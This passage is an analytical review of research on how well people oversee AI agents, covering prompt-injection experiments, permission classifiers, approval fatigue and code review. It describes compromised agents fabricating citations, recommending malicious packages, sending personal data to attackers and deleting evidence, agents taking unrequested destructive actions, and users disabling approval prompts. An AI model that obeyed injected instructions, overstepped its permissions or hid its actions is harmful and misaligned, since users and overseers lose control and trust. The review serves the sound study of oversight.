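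| Perception | Get a medical report from a depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed |
| Perception | Assess a job applicant's code | Gave a flawed evaluation |
| Perception | Answer a question with cited sources | Stopped searching the web and made up citations |
| Memory | Get a software package recommended | Recommended a malicious package |
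| Memory | Book a health appointment and a flight | Put the traveller's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Memory | Review and answer email | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Action | Choose the best transport option | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

Each participant did three of these tasks in about 40 minutes. The agents ran on GPT-4o. The attacks took effect 98.9% of the time in the researchers' own trials.

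In the hiring task, the participant read a card that assigned a role, such as project manager, and the goal of finding the best candidate for a particular job. The workspace contained a chat window and the CVs as PDF files. When the participant asked for help, the agent ranked the candidates and gave reasons. Instructions in an invisible layer of one candidate's PDF made the agent rank that person too high and credit them with relevant strengths that the CV didn't support. Anyone who opened the file saw a normal CV, so the participant could catch the problem only by comparing the agent's praise with the CV.

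A questionnaire then asked, among other things, how much participants trusted the result and whether anything about it seemed unusual. HAT-Lab logs every message and click, but most of the published results come from the questionnaires. Participants did not have to approve individual tool calls, so the study is more relevant to OWASP's Human Manipulation threat (T15) than to approval fatigue.

### What the 8.6% and the 2.7% count

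Li and colleagues count an attack as perceived if the participant answered "Yes" or "Unsure" when asked whether anything was unusual or questionable, and as correctly identified only if the participant also described how the attack worked. In the group that got the weakest warning, a single disclaimer at the start, the perception rate was 8.6% and the identification rate was 2.7%. Across all three warning groups, the perception rate was 14.1%.

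Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it seems to be a share of tasks. The group with the weakest warning had 183 people, and no whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%. Each person did three tasks, though, and 47 out of 549 tasks does come to 8.6%. If so, more than nine in ten attacks in that group went unreported. Another table lists 85 of all 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their tasks.

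Neither figure is a catch rate, because noticing something odd is different from rejecting the agent's result. Someone who answered "Unsure" may still have hired the wrong candidate, while someone who turned down the agent's choice because the CV looked weak would have been safe without knowing about the hidden text. The study also had no honest agents, so it gives no false alarm rate. Some of the people who reported something odd may have noticed an ordinary language model mistake.

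### Confidence, expertise and checking

Before the tasks, 97% of participants reported at least moderate trust in AI systems, about 76% said they often checked AI output, and about 75% felt sure they could spot problems. None of these answers predicted who would notice the attacks. The perception rate was 8.0% among the more confident participants and 8.9% among the less confident, and those who said they often checked did no better than those who didn't.

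*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same gap between confidence and performance in programming. In the experiment, 36 people completed tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that produced no error. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

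It is less clear whether sceptical people do better. Li and colleagues describe a "security mindset", a habit of questioning the agent, as the main difference between people who noticed attacks and people who didn't. The 85 people who noticed something started with slightly lower trust in AI (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96), but in a later analysis in the paper, initial trust made no difference. Some of the paper's significance figures also differ between text and tables, including the one for the difference in initial vigilance, which is significant in the text but not in the table.

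The strongest predictors of noticing an attack were ratings of the agent during the task. People who had little trust in a particular result noticed 23% of the attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. But they reported their trust and whether they had noticed an attack on the same questionnaire. A person who has just spotted a made-up citation will naturally report low trust in the answer, so noticing the attack could have caused the low trust.

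Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox". Technical professionals perceived fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings, for example 6.8% against 9.6% in the weakest-warning group. When an agent recommended the malicious package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output and assumed the process behind it was sound. That's plausible, and people who claimed to know a subject were no better protected in Danry's experiments either. But the paper gives no significance test for the gaps, and with 69 professionals and 114 others in the weakest-warning group, the difference between 6.8% and 9.6% could easily be due to chance. The result for education is firmer. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with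 less education. It's safest to conclude only that expertise didn't help, because the evidence that it hurt is weaker.

### Six ways of missing an attack

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues drew six patterns of thinking that lead people to miss attacks:

- Task-focused tunneling, where the job takes up all of a person's attention and leaves none for security.
- Partial verification, where someone checks the first few results and trusts the rest.
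- Utility override, where the agent is so useful that the person sets aside known risks.
- Transparency preference, where the person takes a security warning as a sign of a well-made system.
- Algorithmic adherence, where the person assumes that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- Vigilance degradation, where good experiences make the person check less over time.

One student described partial verification by saying, "I only checked the first few things if they matched". This is a reasonable way to judge an honest agent whose mistakes are spread evenly through its work, but it fails when an attacker compromises the agent halfway through a session.

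The evidence for these patterns is quotations, and the paper doesn't count how many participants showed each one. Li and colleagues also propose that the patterns occur in sequence, with usefulness leading to shallow checks and then to people giving up their own judgement. A 40-minute session is too short to show such a sequence, and the researchers call for longer studies.

They also describe an "Awareness-Action Gap", in which people recognise risky tasks but don't behave more carefully in them. Participants rated the attack on the medical report the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. But the sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation in the question that asks how severe it is. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants were rating the danger in hindsight, and the figures are not evidence of what they knew while doing the task.

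### Warnings that reassure

The researchers gave each participant one of three warnings. The first was the disclaimer at the start, which only 24% noticed. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every response from the agent. The third was a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the task until the participant acknowledged it. Perception rates were 8.6%, 20% and 25% respectively. Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the dialog box.

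Interrupting people helped, but even when a box appeared over suspicious output, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. Some of the improvement may not reflect better judgement, since a person who has just dismissed an alert has an easy reason to answer "Yes" when asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Participants also identified the problem correctly more often, which is better evidence that the box helped them understand it. Inconsistent reporting of group sizes also weakens the comparison. Li and colleagues write that they randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their tables show 183, 60 and 60, and only the table figures produce their overall rate of 14.1%.

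The benefit depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Attacks perceived with the disclaimer | Attacks perceived with the dialog box |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how much effort checking takes. A participant can quickly look over a letter or open a cited page, but checking a fare or an email's authenticity takes more work. This agrees with the maze experiments, where explanations helped only when checking them was easier than doing the task. The table's last column is probably based on about 20 people per task, so 15% would be three people.

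Warnings also had an unwelcome effect on people who missed the attack. Those who got the icon or the dialog box often reported that their trust in AI had gone up, more so than those who got only the disclaimer. One participant wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who saw the dialog box and still missed the attack gave the highest ratings for pleasantness (4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed it). Li and colleagues treat the high ratings as a sign that users value the interruption. Users may well value it, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are protected here, as it was in Buçinca's experiment.

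Participants rated trust and pleasantness themselves at the end of the session, and the study doesn't show that the reassured participants went on to check less. If they did check less, a warning that someone sees but doesn't act on could leave them worse off than no warning.

### Whether experience makes people careful

Li and colleagues argue that exposing people to simulated attacks is a good way to train them, and propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator". Their evidence is that, in the two groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of those who perceived an attack answered "Yes" when asked whether they would be more cautious with agents in future. In their introduction they attribute this to "deceived users", but the result describes people who noticed the attack.

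The claim is about behaviour, but the evidence is only what participants said they would do. The researchers didn't bring anyone back for a second round of tasks. Participants had also just learned that the study was about hidden attacks, which made "Yes" the natural answer. In the same study, people who said they often checked AI output were no better at noticing attacks than those who didn't. Training may still work, but its effect could be narrow, since Becker's students got better mainly at finding the kind of target they had practised on.

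*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure by recording what people did with bad advice. The researchers told 15 participants that they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot and had them set up a work laptop with its help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. They then checked whether the changes participants made on a real Windows system matched the advice.

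Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. They were more suspicious of bad advice on screen locks and encryption, which clashed with what they knew. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the justification, that one program may catch what another misses, matched what they already believed. This resembles the case in which an agent's explanation has no visible fault.

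The share of participants who followed bad advice is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Participants in the antivirus task were instructed to act on the chatbot's advice and had no internet access to check it. The participant's remark that gives the paper its title suggests that at least one person recognised the advice as wrong but followed it because that seemed to be the task. Employees who follow a company's official assistant may reason the same way.

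### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

An agent can also mislead its user without an attacker controlling it, because it influences which parts of a web page the user looks at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns, and first tested six agents on them. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, was the most robust. It avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

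Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. When overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent at work, with its written plan in one panel and the web page in another. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal. The table shows how often people avoided the manipulation. Its first five rows are the patterns on which Operator had stopped to ask. The averages come from the paper's figures for each pattern.

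| Manipulation | Working alone | Overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-ticked box agreeing to share data | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
| A subscription that requires sharing data | 25% | 50% |
| A data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20% | 33% |
| A pop-up that demands an account | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Average of all 16 | 72% | 85% |

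Tang and colleagues write that oversight made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by their figures people did better in ten, the same in four and worse in two. About 11 people saw each pattern in each condition, so the 40% and 25% in the row for the pop-up are probably four of 10 people and three of 12.

Overseeing Operator was safer than browsing alone, but much of the improvement may be due to Operator itself. It had already avoided 11 of the patterns without help, so on those the person mostly had to let it continue. The five patterns on which it had asked for a decision are more like approval prompts. On those, overseers avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, though that was better than the 33% they managed when browsing alone.

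The overseers mostly noticed odd behaviour by the agent, and they often stopped the task when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They could avoid a manipulation this way without recognising it. They reported seeing no deceptive design in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the interviews suggest a reason for it. Several people looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulative claims about the others. One person accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, but later, back on the website, decided that the pack was perhaps too small.

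The display made oversight harder. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the page, and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing took attention that participants could have used to examine the page.

The scoring also favours caution. For the pop-up and two of the data-sharing patterns, a person could succeed only by giving up on the task, so someone who refused every request would have scored perfectly on those. Someone who didn't mind creating an account counted as a failure.

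### What participants could have checked

Low detection is a fair criticism of human oversight only if people had a reason to look and some means of finding the problem. In HAT-Lab, the means varied by task. Participants could see the false citations and the odd spelling, but only someone who knew the competitor's real fare could have noticed the added $10, and the email agent deleted the evidence of what it had done. Averaging these tasks into one figure combines people who didn't look with people who had little to find. Tang's overseers were limited in a different way because they watched a video. They could let the agent continue or stop it, but they couldn't scroll down to a clause it hadn't opened.

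Participants also had little personal reason to check. HAT-Lab paid them €9 an hour whether or not the chosen candidate was good, and its tutorial encouraged a natural, task-oriented mindset. Tang's participants entered a fictional person's details, so agreeing to share data didn't expose their own. One said they wouldn't want an agent to shop for them because "it's my money", which suggests that people would check their own purchases more carefully. But people using their own agents also have deadlines and months of good experience with the tool, and nobody asks them after each task whether anything looked strange, so they may check less.

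Those questions may have made participants more alert. After each task, Tang's participants read a definition of deceptive design and answered whether they had just seen any, so from the second task on they knew roughly what to look for. HAT-Lab's participants faced an attack in every task, whereas a real user may go months without one. The experiments on rare targets suggest that real users would notice an even smaller share of attacks, though they would also have longer to discover the damage.

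## Experiments on spotting a dangerous request among routine ones

HAT-Lab's participants judged finished results, whereas a person approving an agent's tool calls has to notice a rare dangerous request among many harmless ones. Anthropic published the largest experiment on this task in August 2026, in the same post that announced a permission classifier as Claude Code's new default reviewer.

### One dangerous command per session

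Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

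The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they refused only six that it allowed. Anthropic gives only these totals, but a full table of tester and classifier decisions can be calculated from them.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
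| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The gain is small partly because the testers caught so little overall, but they also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed, not six. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

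The testers caught one extra danger for every 175 or so dangerous commands, which raised the combined catch rate by about half a percentage point. With the worked model's illustrative base rate of 1 in 1,000, a person would have to review about 175,000 requests to catch one extra danger. At 15 seconds each, that takes about 730 hours, to prevent an accident that would take 100 hours to repair in the model. A better reviewer would change the result considerably. Someone who caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%.

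### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was launching the classifier. Its engineers had also made up their minds before the study, having already written in a post about building the classifier that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic doesn't list the commands it planted or say how many different ones there were. If it drew them from the categories its classifier targets, such as destructive or irreversible actions, the classifier had an advantage.

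The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in a disposable environment that couldn't be damaged. Under the expected-value formula, someone who suffers no harm from a miss should approve nearly everything. People might well be more careful on their own machines, but real stakes don't guarantee better performance. The radiologists, for example, missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

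Any bias would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. For people to match the classifier, 794 of the 910 testers who approved the command would have had to refuse it under realistic conditions. The 13.6% is a weak estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands, but the finding that the classifier catches more of them is fairly solid.

However, a classifier's catch rate depends on what it has to catch. Anthropic's earlier tests found that its classifier missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had overstepped, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, though Anthropic had used some of the same examples to make the improvements. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an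 independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, partly because the classifier didn't check every kind of action.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the study with testers. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, accepted its main conclusion the day after the announcement, writing that confirmation fatigue is real. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the classifier's results on prompt injection. He also doubted that any version of the classifier could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. A person would probably approve that installation too. The study planted only clearly dangerous commands, so its results don't cover attacks of this kind.

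### The missing false alarms

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the 13.6% is hard to interpret. If they refused 3%, the share of prompts that Claude Code users refuse, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, well below that of either reviewer in the worked model. If they refused only one safe command in 1,000, their d′ was about 2, meaning they could tell the commands apart reasonably well but were very reluctant to refuse. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, they did no better than guessing.

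The comparison also omits the classifier's false alarm rate. Resilient Cyber reports a rate of 0.4% on real traffic in the earlier tests, so the classifier probably didn't reach 89% by blocking everything that looked unusual.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry, 34 of whom allowed or refused every action of an assistant during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond the tasks in relatively mild ways, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so their false alarm rate was about 6%.

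That catch rate is more than four times the one in Anthropic's study, and several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of Yan's requests deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. Whether some of the actions overreached was a matter of taste. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 30 of the 34 participants let it. They blocked 68% of the other overreaching actions.

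Yan also tested whether people do better with a shorter queue. Another 44 participants saw only the ten actions a model had picked for human review, including all seven overreaching ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group that saw everything, but they blocked no more of the overreach (53.9%). The worked model predicts that more time and a higher base rate both help. They may not have helped here because the participants could see what the assistant was trying to do and often didn't mind. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anybody, so the comparison is a poor test of fatigue.

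### From 17% to 5%

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. The drop in the testers' catch rate is the most direct evidence so far for approval fatigue with AI agents.

The figures don't show that any tester became less careful, though. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. If no stage of the session had a catch rate above 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means that the late group had at most about 300 testers, who made about 15 catches between them.

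Testers who click quickly get through more prompts in the same time, so the late group may have contained more people who never read them. Suppose some testers read the prompts and catch 30% of dangerous commands, others click through and catch 2%, and nobody tires. A group with 54% readers would then catch 17%, and a group with 11% readers would catch 5%. A difference in the share of readers could therefore produce the whole decline, but only if it was very large. Some real decline in attention seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

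After 50 harmless prompts in a test environment, a tester may pay less attention because they reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, not because they are tired. Anthropic could have separated these explanations by randomizing the position of the dangerous command and giving some testers a break before it.

Studies of code review follow the same people over time, which Anthropic's study couldn't do. *Habituation at the Gate* compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, and found the rise in approvals described earlier. But the reviewers also took longer to submit their reviews as they gained experience, which doesn't look like hasty clicking. The paper suggests that they may have had a growing backlog and left routine changes from agents until last. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation in both approvals and the wording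 of review comments. It found a fairly steady rise in approvals but no matching deterioration in the comments. Neither study planted known dangers, so neither can rule out that reviewers approved more partly because the agents' code improved.

### Code that looks finished

Anthropic's study recorded only whether a tester approved the command. It therefore counts a tester who read the command and judged it harmless in that environment the same as one who never looked at it. *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with 36 programmers mentioned earlier, is much smaller but tracked people's checking step by step.

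Each participant did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In every round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one was wrong but passed the automatic checks, and one was wrong and failed them, with a comment that exposed the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, and a watch measured their heart activity and breathing.

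Participants readily noticed the solutions that visibly failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers recorded where the other 43 attempts went wrong.

| What happened with the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
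| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the study required, so these people weren't approving blindly. Most of those who failed had run checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed that function. Only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes, yet participants' average confidence on that task was 4.08 out of 5.

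Of the 43 failures, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. But these ratings, like the trust ratings in HAT-Lab, were given after the task, so finding the bug may have raised them.

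Heart and breathing data didn't differ between caught and missed defects, and the eye-tracking patterns that seemed to separate them mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person with themselves. Time was more closely related to success. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of that gap is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. A company that used review time to measure vigilance would have the same problem, since a reviewer who spots something odd will spend longer on that request.

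Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Anthropic's post describes its testers as professional but gives no breakdown of their skill, so limited understanding of the commands could partly explain their low catch rate.

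### Warnings that wear off

*Looks Fine to Me* also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterward. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a developer who has just caught an agent's mistake would be more alert for only the next request or two.

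Participants improved between rounds, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first and 51% in the second. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they chose their checks better and read the results better. Before that round, the researchers had shown them their first-round scores, feedback that people who approve an agent's commands rarely get. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice with the format may also have helped.

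### Two kinds of oversight

In both experiments, people often accepted an agent's bad work when nothing marked it as bad, even while they were taking part in the process. The difference between the catch rates, 13.6% and 39%, doesn't mean much because the tasks had little in common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks had silent defects and another third failed openly, so participants had good reason to suspect the agent. They also spent minutes on each solution, and checking it was a large part of the job. Anthropic's study is much closer to everyday approvals because the dangerous request was a rare one among dozens of harmless ones. It also compared testers directly with an automated reviewer. It can't show why testers approved the request, so it can't show whether a better prompt would have helped them.

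*Looks Fine to Me* gives a reason to be cautious about that. Its participants had the full code, plenty of time and a tool for running tests, but most still missed the defect because they didn't know what to test. The defects were also ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to hide. Low stakes are a problem in both experiments. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem to deserve much effort.

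Developers who review finished code carefully may not take the same care with approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers have reason to be stricter about actions than about code, since bad code can wait for a later review but a deleted database can't, yet many of these developers were stricter about code.

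## Daily use: product logs, bug reports and developers' accounts

Survey answers like these depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit. Companies that sell coding agents can also record every click in their software. These logs cover real work on a larger scale than any experiment can, but they don't show whether anyone read the prompt before clicking.

### Prompts and plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions, or the two figures may cover different groups of users. As the worked model showed, an approval rate this high is poor evidence of how carefully users check.

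Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the refusal rate for individual prompts. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, but there is also more to object to in a plan. It can contain a dozen design choices on which sensible developers disagree, and users often reject a plan to get a better version, whereas there is little to object to in a command that runs the tests. The 39% is good evidence that many users read plans closely enough to form an opinion, but it doesn't follow that they would refuse many more commands if they read those as closely.

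Other companies publish less. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, which they call illustrative. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those 720. This 99% approval rate is not equivalent to Anthropic's 97%, because no person made the decisions. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

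### Standing permissions

Many users skip approval prompts by writing rules that allow certain commands in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. It adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad.

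It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and about 48% of active users have in effect switched off review of shell commands. In the second case, about 24% of active users have done so.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode, which turns prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure includes both people who once gave standing permission for a test command and people who never see a prompt. The figure for sessions is easier to interpret. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so users aren't asked to approve even the first command.

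The 97% therefore covers only the prompts left after rules and bypass mode have removed the rest. Users who are tired of prompts can turn them off, and then they have no approvals to count. If the most impatient users do this first, the approval rate could even fall while fatigue spreads.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person had given standing permission for a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections switched off. These people work for a company that builds agents, so they probably knew the risks. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with the restrictions, which stop long tasks over mundane network requests and simple scripts.

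### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

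In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions, was 2.4%. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is more relevant than an approval rate because it counts damage done in ordinary work. But users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when changing important production systems, where damage of severity 7 is most likely. Users who follow that advice put more dangerous work into the manual group. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode lets sessions run longer, and longer sessions have more chances to go wrong.

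The flagging alone could also produce the gap. If 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, but the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if the pipeline flagged minor problems more readily in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

The comparison also doesn't show whether people approved the dangerous requests themselves. Manual-mode sessions can still have broad allow rules, so the 6.3% may include requests that a person looked at and approved as well as requests that nobody was asked about. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is better evidence on that point, and it also favours the classifier.

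### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. According to Blockchain News, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by the time they had reached 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work that follows a user's message) when they were new to about 9% when they were experienced.

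Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance but watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Part of the rise in interruptions may just replace refusals, though, because interrupting is the main way left to object once a user has turned off the prompts.

Interrupting works well when the agent has picked a poor approach, but it may come too late to prevent a deletion. Developers also seem to interrupt mostly to redirect the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of coding-agent users mentioned above, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

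Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by the Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions also like the product, and may have trusted it more from the start.

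### Reviewing code when output doubles

Code review is a slower kind of approval, in which a colleague looks at a finished change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company provided records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

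The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of its pull requests were AI-authored, by its own labels. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | By the end |
|---|---|---|
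| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This would be expected if reviewers have a roughly fixed amount of attention and approve the extra pull requests with only a click. But approving without comment doesn't prove inattention. Human review also fell partly because the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period.

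The effect on quality is unclear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a bad change is undone only if somebody notices it, and fewer people were checking. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments, which suggests that reviewers were not indifferent. He and colleagues treat the company as a near-best case for AI adoption, with no limits on its engineers' use of the tools, so the pressure on reviewers may be smaller elsewhere.

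Public projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates in open-source AI projects on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among the heavily automated contributors that the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

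Developers interviewed or surveyed about code review tend to describe a heavier workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports complaints about larger and more frequent changes, pressure to be productive, and colleagues who submit AI-written code without taking care of it. Developers linked these problems to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

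### What 290 bug reports record

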